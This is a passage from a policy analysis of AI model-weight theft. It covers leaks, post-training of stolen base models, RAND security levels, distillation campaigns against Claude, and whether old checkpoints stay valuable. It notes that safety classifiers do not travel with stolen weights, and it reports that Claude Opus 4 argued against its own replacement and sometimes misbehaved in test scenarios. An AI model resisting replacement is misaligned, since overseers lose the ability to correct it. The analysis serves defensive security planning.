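Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, but this separate software makes them perform very differently at hacking. Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of leading AI models. When a classifier detects such a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. As a result, Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Mythos 5 is far better than Opus 4.8 at building exploits. Because the classifiers are not part of the weights, a stolen copy of Fable 5 would be as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

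The same applies to biology. Anthropic gave six two-person teams, each with a biologist and an AI specialist, 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan a defence of rice crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without such a specialist produced better plans than all three teams with one. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to measure the effect precisely, and the task was defensive, but the result suggests that the model can substitute for some scarce expertise.

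Anthropic concluded that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting these biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were prioritising this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. Anthropic kept the arrangement in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are also two configurations of one model, according to their *System Card* (2026).

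### Two early leaks

RAND cites two leaks, one of base models and one of a finished model. In February 2023, Meta began giving researchers who applied access to LLaMA, a set of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. About a week later, someone posted the weights publicly. LLaMA could continue a text but was poor at following instructions.

In March, researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had written. The result, Alpaca, cost less than $600 to make and followed simple instructions about as well as the OpenAI model in the team's own small comparison. Academics could get LLaMA from Meta, so Alpaca did not depend on the leak, but anyone with a leaked copy could follow the published method.

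The Mistral leak was different because the model already followed instructions, so people could download it and start chatting. An anonymous user uploaded it in January 2024 under the name "miqu". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Hobbyists also converted it into a trainable form and blended it with related models.

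After a public leak, most downloaders' skill matters little, because one capable group can finish training the model and share the result. A spy agency or criminal group that keeps a stolen base model to itself has to rely on its own people to finish it.

### Finishing someone else's model

Alpaca was a weak model even for its time. INTELLECT-3 better shows what a capable team can now do with another company's base model. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained it from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released openly (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). Z.ai had also post-trained this base model and released the result as GLM-4.5-Air, so we can compare the two companies' post-training on identical starting weights.

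The report on INTELLECT-3 has 22 authors, who used 512 H200 chips for two months, including trial runs. If every chip ran the whole time, that comes to about 750,000 GPU-hours, or $2.2 million at the rental price of $3 an hour assumed earlier. They first fine-tuned the model on about 217 billion tokens of examples, many containing reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1-0528. After a smaller round of fine-tuning on tool use, they applied reinforcement learning to mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, web research and software repair.

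| Test | GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | INTELLECT-3 (Prime Intellect) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 84.6 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.5 | 69.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 73.9 | 81.9 |

Prime Intellect's model beat the original developer's on all six tests, and its scores were still rising when training stopped. Prime Intellect ran the tests itself, but used the same settings for both models. A bigger limitation is that none of the tests involves long agent tasks, the kind of work that matters most for hacking. Prime Intellect also published its software, training tasks and recipe, which would save another team much of the work.

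Cursor's Composer 2, from March 2026, is a larger and more specialised example. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by Moonshot with about a trillion parameters. It pre-trained the model further, mostly on code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where the model had the same tools that Cursor's customers' agents use. The training job ran on chips in three regions.

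| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

CursorBench consists of tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers. Composer 2 scored higher on it than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) and came close to GPT-5.4 (63.9). CursorBench is the test that most resembles Composer 2's training, so the 25-point gain probably overstates the general improvement. Composer 2 scored only 0.7 points higher than Moonshot had reported for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug-fixing in several programming languages. Moonshot had apparently already achieved most of what Cursor's training could add there.

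It is unclear whether Cursor built Composer 2 from a Kimi checkpoint saved before or after Moonshot's own post-training. If it was saved after, Composer 2 is evidence of what a thief could add to a finished model.

### Would a skilled thief prefer the base model?

A skilled thief might prefer the base model, while an unskilled one might need the finished model. INTELLECT-3 gives some support to the idea that skilled thieves would prefer the base model, since a team that can outdo the developer's post-training has less use for it. A base model also has no refusals to remove. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make a model lose some of its rarer solutions, which a thief might want to keep.

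But the finished model would usually still be more valuable to a thief, because it already contains the results of the developer's expensive post-training. Prime Intellect could also fine-tune on reasoning from R1-0528, a strong finished model, whereas a thief with one of the world's best base models might find no available model whose outputs were good enough to reproduce everything the developer's post-training had added.

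Cursor's results also weaken the argument about lost solutions. During Composer 2's reinforcement learning, the model's average score improved, and so did its score when Cursor counted only the best of several attempts. Cursor thinks this suggests that the training did more than make existing solutions more common. Composer 2 is far larger than the models Yue and colleagues tested, and it trained on long agent tasks, where reinforcement learning seems most likely to add abilities. If leading companies' agent training works the same way, a thief with only the base model would lack some abilities no matter how many attempts they made.

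A thief's skill mainly reduces how much they lose by getting the base model instead of the finished one. A skilled thief might still choose the base model if they wanted to build a specialized model whose training differs greatly from the developer's, or if the released model's refusals were unusually hard to remove.

The evidence for the second half of the claim is stronger. In METR's test of GPT-4, the finished version did far better than the base model in the same simple scaffold. An amateur could close part of such a gap, since Alpaca showed that cheap fine-tuning can teach a base model to follow instructions, but learning to work as an agent for hours is much harder.

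An amateur can get help from a finished model just by asking. In one of Anthropic's trials, seven chemists used the helpful-only version to plan an imaginary attack with a chemical agent, and three planned one using only the internet. All had PhDs in chemistry, but Anthropic classed them as non-experts in this field. The model gave its users a significant advantage over the other group. It helped people more if they already knew more, so skill in the subject matters even when a thief needs no skill in training models.

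### Why unfinished checkpoints may be easier to reach

A developer serves its released model from systems built for that purpose, but unfinished checkpoints sit on training and research systems, where the software changes constantly and more people may need to work with them. There are also many more unfinished checkpoints than released models. During INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning, 16 servers trained the model while another 44 ran copies of it to generate new attempts at training tasks. For Composer 2, Cursor sent updated weights after every training step to clusters in the United States and Europe, where it ran the model with a partner company. These setups are ordinary, and both projects started from weights that anyone could download. A company that trained a secret model in the same way would have to protect every server and cluster that held its weights.

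RAND warns that strong security around the main copy of the weights doesn't help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. Its benchmarks therefore cover training systems and research on large trained models, as well as the systems that serve customers. At SL2, a company has to keep track of the copies on its network. At SL3, it has to manage storage centrally and let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL5, it has to keep all weights that are not serving users on a network with no outside connection. Some experts RAND consulted wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

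A newer draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes what SL5 would require for training. It was written for a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The strictest rules apply to "covered models", which pass capability thresholds set by the company. A company must train, fine-tune and run these models inside weight enclaves, isolated systems that each occupy a single building. Only tested and signed code may run there, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights.

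These rules forbid direct network connections between enclaves, so Cursor could not have trained Composer 2 across continents in its usual way. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest that sites could instead synchronise their training once a day using encrypted storage devices carried between them. They concede that the rules may make some multi-site training infeasible.

The draft has no separate rule for unfinished checkpoints, and its definition of a covered model leaves their status uncertain. Alder's March checkpoint would score below the threshold on almost any test of dangerous abilities, so a company that applied its thresholds to each file separately could store it outside the enclave with the lower-risk models. But a few more months of training would turn that checkpoint into a model that scores above the threshold. The requirement to train covered models inside an enclave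 makes sense only if the company decides that a model is covered before training ends, and therefore before the decisive tests.

Testing checkpoints during the run would help. Anthropic already evaluates several snapshots of a model and considers how the results change during training. But tests of a base model show little of what post-training will add, and by the time a later checkpoint crosses a threshold, the earlier ones have spent weeks or months under weaker protection. RAND raises the possibility of protecting potentially risky models by default until they have been assessed. For Alder, that would mean giving every checkpoint the protection planned for the finished model, starting in the first week of January.

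## What does a thief need besides the weights?

A thief who copies Alder's base model in May doesn't get what the developer's engineers know about finishing its training: which examples to fine-tune on, which tasks to train with, in what order, and which settings ruin a long training run. The value of the stolen file depends on whether the thief already has that knowledge, can steal it too, or can read it in a published paper.

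### The other inputs

A thief needs the recipe, which is the know-how for a stage of training. Some of that know-how can be stated in a sentence, such as DeepSeek's decision to fine-tune V3.2 on the answers of specialist models. Creating the training tasks and their graders takes much more work, since DeepSeek used tens of thousands of tasks and needed a way to check the answers to each. A thief also needs data for fine-tuning, and engineers who can tell a promising training run from a failing one.

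Compute for further training, which is separate from the compute needed to run the finished model, is probably the easiest input to buy. At the rental prices used earlier, this training cost about $200,000 for R1-Zero and at most $2.2 million for INTELLECT-3. These figures exclude most of what a company spends on learning how to do the training. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3 excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A thief wouldn't need all that hardware, but would have to repeat some of the experiments or obtain their results.

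### Why weights and recipes are worth more together

The table gives invented values, in millions of dollars, for what a thief could gain from Alder's base model and the recipe for finishing it.

| | Without the recipe | With the recipe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the weights | 0 | 10 |
| With the weights | 20 | 100 |

Two inputs are complements if having both is worth more than the sum of each alone:

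V(both) > V(weights only) + V(recipe only)

In this example, the weights and the recipe are complements, because together they are worth $100 million to a thief, while the weights alone are worth $20 million and the recipe alone $10 million. The weights therefore add $90 million for a thief who already has the recipe. Keeping the recipe secret lowers the value of stealing the weights by $70 million, from $90 million to $20 million.

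Whether the weights and the recipe are complements depends on which file the thief takes. October's finished model already contains the results of the recipe, so its weights alone might be worth $90 million, and the weights and recipe together $95 million. That is less than the sum of their separate values, $90 million and $10 million, so the two would no longer be complements. Hiding the recipe would then do almost nothing to make the finished weights less attractive.

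The value of the weights also depends on the thief. A company that already has a good base model could apply a stolen recipe to it, so the recipe alone might be worth $60 million to that company. If the recipe and Alder's weights together were still worth $100 million, the weights would add only $40 million.

### RAND's study of stolen know-how

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's earlier work on weights to the techniques and design know-how behind AI models. They point out that a thief can use stolen weights immediately, without further research. Stolen know-how doesn't include a model to run, but a thief can apply it to successive generations of models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn language models into assistants. Someone who had stolen the method before it was published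 could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterward.

They add that a training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. A thief without these could still sell the recipe.

Weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them, most obviously the architecture. A thief who ran a finished model could read its full reasoning, which the developer may hide from customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports, for example, that Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, partly because summaries are less useful for training another model.

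Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide know-how into methods for pre-training, post-training, and running models. Their post-training category covers techniques that greatly improve a base model after its main training, typically at low cost, such as human feedback and fine-tuning that changes only a small share of the parameters. They put scaffolds in the category for running models. They think the last two categories may need particular attention, because small teams or even individuals could use such methods to get more out of publicly available base models. The same methods would work on a stolen base model.

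In May 2025 RAND held a workshop where 20 experts in AI research, safety, and hardware and software security judged which attackers could use which methods of theft, and whether the proposed defences would stop them. They found that an idea's strategic value has little to do with how easy the idea is to protect. Unlike terabytes of weights, the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The experts worried most about human spying and about employees who talk too freely.

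RAND's five insight security levels (ISLs) correspond to the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. Each ISL includes the measures of the matching weight level and adds others, such as these:

| Level | Examples of added measures |
| --- | --- |
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection; private copies of AI models for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
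| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of who may enter; monitoring for insiders; no personal devices for research |
| ISL4 | Isolated networks; encryption between compartments; limits on travel and remote work |
| ISL5 | Vetted staff; no remote work; nobody in more than one top compartment; living quarters on site |

A company can confine weights to servers, but its researchers have to discuss methods to improve them. The upper ISLs therefore disrupt daily work even more than the upper levels for weights do. The experts disagreed about whether the benefits justified the disruption. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted the need for measures such as soundproofed and shielded rooms, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential.

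Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its know-how. An attacker able to copy that company's weights could probably also get its recipes, since they would have the weaker protection. The developer should then assume that such an attacker has both, and use the $100 million in the table instead of the $20 million.

These levels are based on expert judgement, and nobody has measured how often know-how leaks from AI companies. But a thief may not need to steal a recipe if someone else soon works it out and publishes it.

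### How long do recipes stay scarce?

OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It said o1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but kept the training details secret and hid the full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, with a paper that explained R1's training method. In DeepSeek's own comparison, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1.

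The 130 days run from o1's first public appearance to a published recipe for a model of similar strength. Someone who had stolen the method from OpenAI before September would have had a longer head start. DeepSeek may have begun its own work before o1 appeared, in which case copying took it less time than the dates suggest.

Reasoning models are also an easy case for rivals to copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use them as an example of an idea that outsiders can readily notice and reverse-engineer, unlike a subtle training trick that leaves no visible trace. Rivals who saw o1 knew that the approach worked. A trick that nobody outside the company has heard of could stay secret for years, so four months is a poor estimate for recipes in general.

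The gap between finished models gives another rough indication. DeepSeek's report on V4, which Lawfare quotes, puts the model "approximately three to six months" behind the best. A company can close such a gap with better data or more compute, without learning its rivals' methods. But it would be hard to explain how DeepSeek got so close if secret recipes gave the leading companies a lead of several years.

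Open projects now publish a good deal about how they train their models. DeepSeek described R1's training algorithm, rewards, number of training steps and computing costs, and later explained how it built the training tasks for V3.2. Prime Intellect went further with INTELLECT-3 and released the training software and the tasks themselves.

However, DeepSeek did not release R1's training code or data with the model. The leading American companies disclose much less. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the architecture, the training compute and the make-up of the data. Companies also seldom publish their best training tasks and graders, or the failed experiments that a newcomer would otherwise spend months repeating.

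INTELLECT-3's results suggest that public recipes are already competitive with at least one company's own for mathematics, short programs and exam questions. A thief would find it hardest to catch up on long agent tasks, because these need elaborate practice environments and the leading companies probably have many more of them than open projects do.

### Training data from other models

A thief can use another model to generate some of the missing training data, as Prime Intellect did with DeepSeek's R1-0528. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used the open-weight Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. Such distillation is routine. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that large companies distil their own best models into cheaper ones, such as Google's Gemini Flash, and that academics commonly distil companies' models for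 research.

Companies object when someone breaks their terms of use to collect huge numbers of outputs, often through fake accounts. The legal position is unclear. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that neither American nor Chinese law has a clear, usable definition of distillation.

The best teacher for a stolen copy of Alder's base model might be the finished Alder, which the developer sells to the public. Both come from the same pre-training, so the base model already has most of the knowledge behind the finished model's answers. The thief would have to collect enough of those answers without being noticed. Recent campaigns suggest how many answers people can collect, although their purpose was to train companies' own models rather than stolen ones.

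In an advisory issued on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The data included material for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with a focus on reasoning, coding and agent work, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies acknowledged that distillation is common practice, but called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns but, SecureWorld notes, offered no direct evidence that it had directed them.

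The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. If they are right, a thief without such data would need a bigger budget than DeepSeek's figures suggest. But most of the models that SecureWorld lists as DeepSeek's targets, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, came out after V3 and R1, so they cannot have contributed to the original versions of either. Some of the GPT-4 models on the list could have. Distillation also can't fully explain R1-Zero, since a program rather than another model graded its answers during reinforcement learning.

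Anthropic published its own figures the same month.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

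These numbers are larger than earlier ones. Fortune (2026) reported that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The September total for Alibaba overlaps with that figure, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

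Not every exchange is a training example. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot saved at least some of the answers for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Even so, the totals far exceed the 52,000 answers used to train Alpaca, and Anthropic found in its own experiments that a model can improve significantly with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

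None of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's Commerce Ministry called them unfounded and threatened to retaliate against measures that suppress Chinese companies, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026). In an earlier reply about Moonshot (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*), the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that the practice was widespread in both countries.

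Those replies don't address Anthropic's counts, but outsiders can't check the counts, which come from Anthropic's own investigation of its competitors. Anthropic has also lobbied for action against those competitors. Other American companies want a narrower response. Caixin Global reports that in July, Nvidia published a letter with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised collection of data.

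Distillation has limits for a thief who wants dangerous abilities. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to collect hacking data from Fable 5, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another company's model. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos 5, which the public can't use. Someone with the weights of Mythos 5 would face neither obstacle. However, Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help someone gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects.

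Developers may also struggle to stop others from copying their models' reasoning. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports an October finding that a flaw in an OpenAI process could have made distilling the reasoning of OpenAI's models cheaper.

### Can AI systems do the post-training?

The same investigation found companies using Claude for work that a thief would otherwise need engineers to do. Alibaba used it to help develop reinforcement learning environments. Z.ai used it to write tasks, solutions and tests, judge other models' answers, and filter training data. SenseTime, another Chinese company, used it to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. DeepSeek had already used a model to create practice environments for V3.2.

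Together, these cases cover much of the routine work of post-training, but none shows an AI system doing all of it unaided. The companies also all have experienced engineers who could choose the goals and notice mistakes, so the cases don't show how far a criminal group without such people would get. Knowing which experiment to run next, or when a rising score means that the model has learned to fool its grader, may be harder to automate than writing tasks for the model.

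That help is improving, though. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 did clearly better than Mythos 5 on the company's test of how far a model can substitute for its researchers. The test covers more than post-training, but the result suggests the strongest models could do a growing share of the work on their successors.

A thief who stole one of those models could use it to write training tasks for a stolen base model, grade the attempts and look for errors in the training code. A stolen copy would also run without the classifiers that block some requests for this kind of work. As models improve, the weights of a finished model increasingly come with some of the expertise needed to train them further. In the example from the earlier table, a thief with this help might get $60 million from Alder's base without the recipe, instead of $20 million.

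### How much protection does a secret recipe give?

Keeping the recipe secret lowers the value of a stolen base model only until the thief gets the recipe or an equivalent. If the thief can use Alder's base for two years and gains value evenly over that time, the values in the table imply that the weights add $20 million if the recipe stays secret throughout and $90 million if the thief has it from the start. If someone publishes an equivalent after a year, the weights add $55 million. If someone publishes one after four months, as happened with o1, the weights add about $78 million, so secrecy removes only about $12 million of the possible $70 million.

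Some thieves would lose less than that. China's leading AI companies have their own post-training methods, engineers and large training datasets. If the Chinese government stole an American base model, it could ask one of these companies to post-train it. The result might be worse than the original developer's, especially at long agent tasks, but the weights would still be of some use even if the developer kept its methods secret.

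A criminal group with a few programmers may be unable to repeat even a published post-training recipe. If the recipe is secret, the group probably can't get most of a base model's value for now. Better AI help with post-training would make this easier.

A developer still has good reasons to guard its recipes, since a thief could use them to improve many future models. ISL2 costs little and would stop some of the careless leaks that worried RAND's experts. But keeping the recipes secret is a weak reason to protect the base model less than the finished one. The developer can't know in advance whether its recipe will stay ahead of published ones for four months or four years, and if the base model has already been stolen, it is too late to protect it when a rival publishes a comparable recipe.

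## Do old checkpoints become more dangerous with time?

Two years after its release, Alder 1.0 is in storage with its base model and hundreds of checkpoints. Because training methods have improved and computing power is cheaper, a thief could do more with any of these files now than at release. But the thief could also download a much better open-weight model than existed then, so old weights usually become less worth stealing with time, even though they can be made more capable.

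### Capability and advantage

As before, *E*(*t*) is the most that anyone can get out of the stored weights at date *t*. Let *O*(*t*) be the most that anyone can get out of the best open-weight model at that date. The advantage of the stored weights is

A(t) = E(t) − O(t)

*E*(*t*) never falls, but *O*(*t*) usually rises faster, because new open-weight models keep appearing and new methods improve open models too. Once the advantage drops below zero, a thief who wants general ability gains nothing from the theft.

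GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and has long since superseded, is one example. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, compared models on a composite of several tests, scaled against the best results of the period. GPT-4o scored 95.5, and in December 2024 DeepSeek's V3, which anyone could download, scored 94.1. The finished GPT-4o's score stayed fixed while open-weight models improved, and they nearly matched it after about seven months.

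The line for GPT-4o's base model rises for longer, assuming o3 came from the same base. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scores 147 on Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by three months on average, so they would have caught up with o3 around July 2025. The base model would have kept its advantage over open models for about 14 months, twice as long as the finished GPT-4o.

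We can only guess what the same base could do today. Epoch AI's frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed it by 8 points on average. Extending that trend puts the best open-weight models near 162 now. If better post-training had kept improving GPT-4o's base by 7 points a year, the rate in Ivanov's data, the base would now reach about 159. It would be far more capable than in 2024 but slightly less capable than models anyone can download for free. The estimate is too rough to show whether the base would be slightly behind those models or slightly ahead, but it makes a large lead unlikely.

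### Modern training on old base models

This calculation assumes that old base models benefit from new recipes as much as new base models do. Researchers can test that by applying the same recipe to base models of different ages.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did this with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters, some trained before November 2023 and some after. At equal pre-training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models gained much more, and both gaps shrank to a statistically insignificant half a point.

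They concluded that the newer models did better mostly because they had more practice at this kind of task during pre-training. As a check, they fine-tuned only the older models and got gains of 9 and 22 points, close to the original gaps. On these tests, then, an old base model stayed behind only if its developer had trained it with less compute, not because of its age.

Results on harder problems are less encouraging for a thief with an old checkpoint. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied one reinforcement learning recipe to ten base models, using about 8,000 mathematics problems for each. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests for five of the models.

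| Base model | Year | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 5.3 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 2024 | 11.3 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 10.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 40.3 | 55.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2025 | 27.6 | 49.6 |

Every model improved. The oldest more than tripled its score but still finished 37 points behind Qwen2.5 7B. The most likely cause of that gap is pre-training data. Zeng and colleagues note that Qwen's developers used a lot of synthetic data, which left their base models able to follow instructions and check their own work before any reinforcement learning. Size can't explain the gap, because the two models are about the same size. Age is a poor explanation too, because Mistral Small also finished behind Qwen2.5 7B, despite being newer and more than three times its size.

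The individual tests help to reconcile the two studies. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B trailed Qwen2.5 7B by 67 points before training and 17 after. On MATH500, which is harder, it trailed by 60 points before and 62 after. An old base model can catch up on easy problems with modest training, but hard problems seem to need something it did not learn in pre-training. However, a training recipe designed for Mistral 7B might have worked better, since with this one the model often produced long stretches of gibberish in mixed languages.

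A thief could also improve an old base model by distilling from stronger models released since its developer trained it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) examined fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which beat their base by 27 points on average. Most of that lead disappeared once the researchers made all the models equally familiar with the tests. But the version that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, a newer model than the base, kept its lead.

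The evidence is thin overall. These experiments use small or medium-sized models and mostly test mathematics. Newer models also tend to have more compute and different data, so the effect of age is hard to isolate. DeepSeek's V3 series shows the effect of successive recipes on one large base model, but nobody appears to have published a test of a current agent-training recipe on leading base models from 2023, 2024 and 2025. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), a review, calls attribution the field's central unresolved question. A model's improvement could come from the base model, the grader, the scaffold or the run-time budget, and many public reports omit the details needed to tell which.

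### When the advantage lasts

An open-weight model can overtake a retired model on average and still be worse at the one task a thief cares about.

Rare data is one possible reason. Suppose Alder's developer had licensed a chemical company's private laboratory records and used them in pre-training. Open-weight models trained without those records could surpass Alder at everything except the chemistry Alder learned from them. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) found that fine-tuning small models improved the format of their answers and their choices between options but could not add knowledge missing from pre-training, so light fine-tuning probably would not close the gap. The thief faces the same limit, since an old model's training data contains nothing about software written later, and the thief would have to supply that information through a search tool or further pre-training.

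Open-weight developers may also leave dangerous skills out on purpose, as Moonshot partly did with hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro. If all of them did so thoroughly, a retired private model with full hacking skills could stay valuable for years. But one capable open model without such filtering would end that advantage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update.

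The third case is a retired model that resembles one still in service. Alder 1.0 and 1.2 have the same base, so a thief could use the old weights to practise attacks on the new model, in private and as often as needed. The thief could also use them to predict what the new model is likely to be good at. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared eighteen post-training runs on two small base models. Independent runs from the same base largely improved on the same rarely solved mathematics problems, but improvements correlated only weakly between the two bases (0.25).

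Related versions of a model can be similar enough for the effects of training one to transfer to another. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) added the weight changes from one version's post-training to another version's weights, which transferred advanced skills. This doesn't prove that a particular attack would carry over from Alder 1.0 to 1.2, but it is a good reason to guard an old model as closely as its newest relative for as long as that relative is in use, regardless of what open-weight models can do.

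### Reasons to keep old weights

A developer could delete old weights if they are a risk, but Anthropic has limited its own freedom to do so. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), it promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from that date on, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise does not mention base models or unfinished checkpoints, so Anthropic remains free to delete those.

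Anthropic gives several reasons for keeping the weights of retired models. Researchers can still learn from past models, especially by comparing them with current ones, and some users value a particular model even after better ones appear. Another reason is safety, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and sometimes misbehaved when it had no other way to prevent the replacement. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less concerning if it keeps their weights. It also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have experiences or preferences that matter morally. It now interviews each model before retirement and records its preferences.

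Developers can store old models cheaply, but the cost of keeping them in service grows roughly in line with the number on offer. Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3 available, although it formally retired the model, released in March 2024, on 5 January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still chat with it and others can apply for access, but Anthropic does not promise this for other models. Taking a model out of service removes one of the main obstacles to strong protection. A model in service has to be on machines that answer requests from the internet, whereas a developer can keep an archived file on disconnected storage in a vault.

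Other developers seem to have promised less. When Anthropic made its announcement, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything seen at other AI labs. That is one observer's impression from a year ago, and a company can keep its old weights without announcing it.

Developers also have practical reasons to keep old checkpoints. An auditor investigating an accident may need the exact version that caused it, and a developer that discovers a flaw in its training data may want to restart from an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A court or regulator could also order a company to preserve a model as evidence.

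Developers have the strongest reason to delete the hundreds of intermediate checkpoints that nobody plans to use again, because each is another file to guard and few have much research value. A developer that is going to delete them should do so soon after training, when the checkpoints' advantage over open-weight models is greatest. Deleting them five years later would remove little risk, because a thief could probably download something better by then.

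### How long does the EU require protection?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to secure the most advanced general-purpose models, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists signatories that include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission can enforce the Act's rules for new models from 2026 and for existing ones from 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

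The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to protect a model's weights until they publish them for download or securely delete them, even if they retire the model first. The protection must stop insiders, outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, and any other attackers the company expects. Companies must also keep documents such as a description of the architecture for at least ten years after release, but they do not have to keep the weights.

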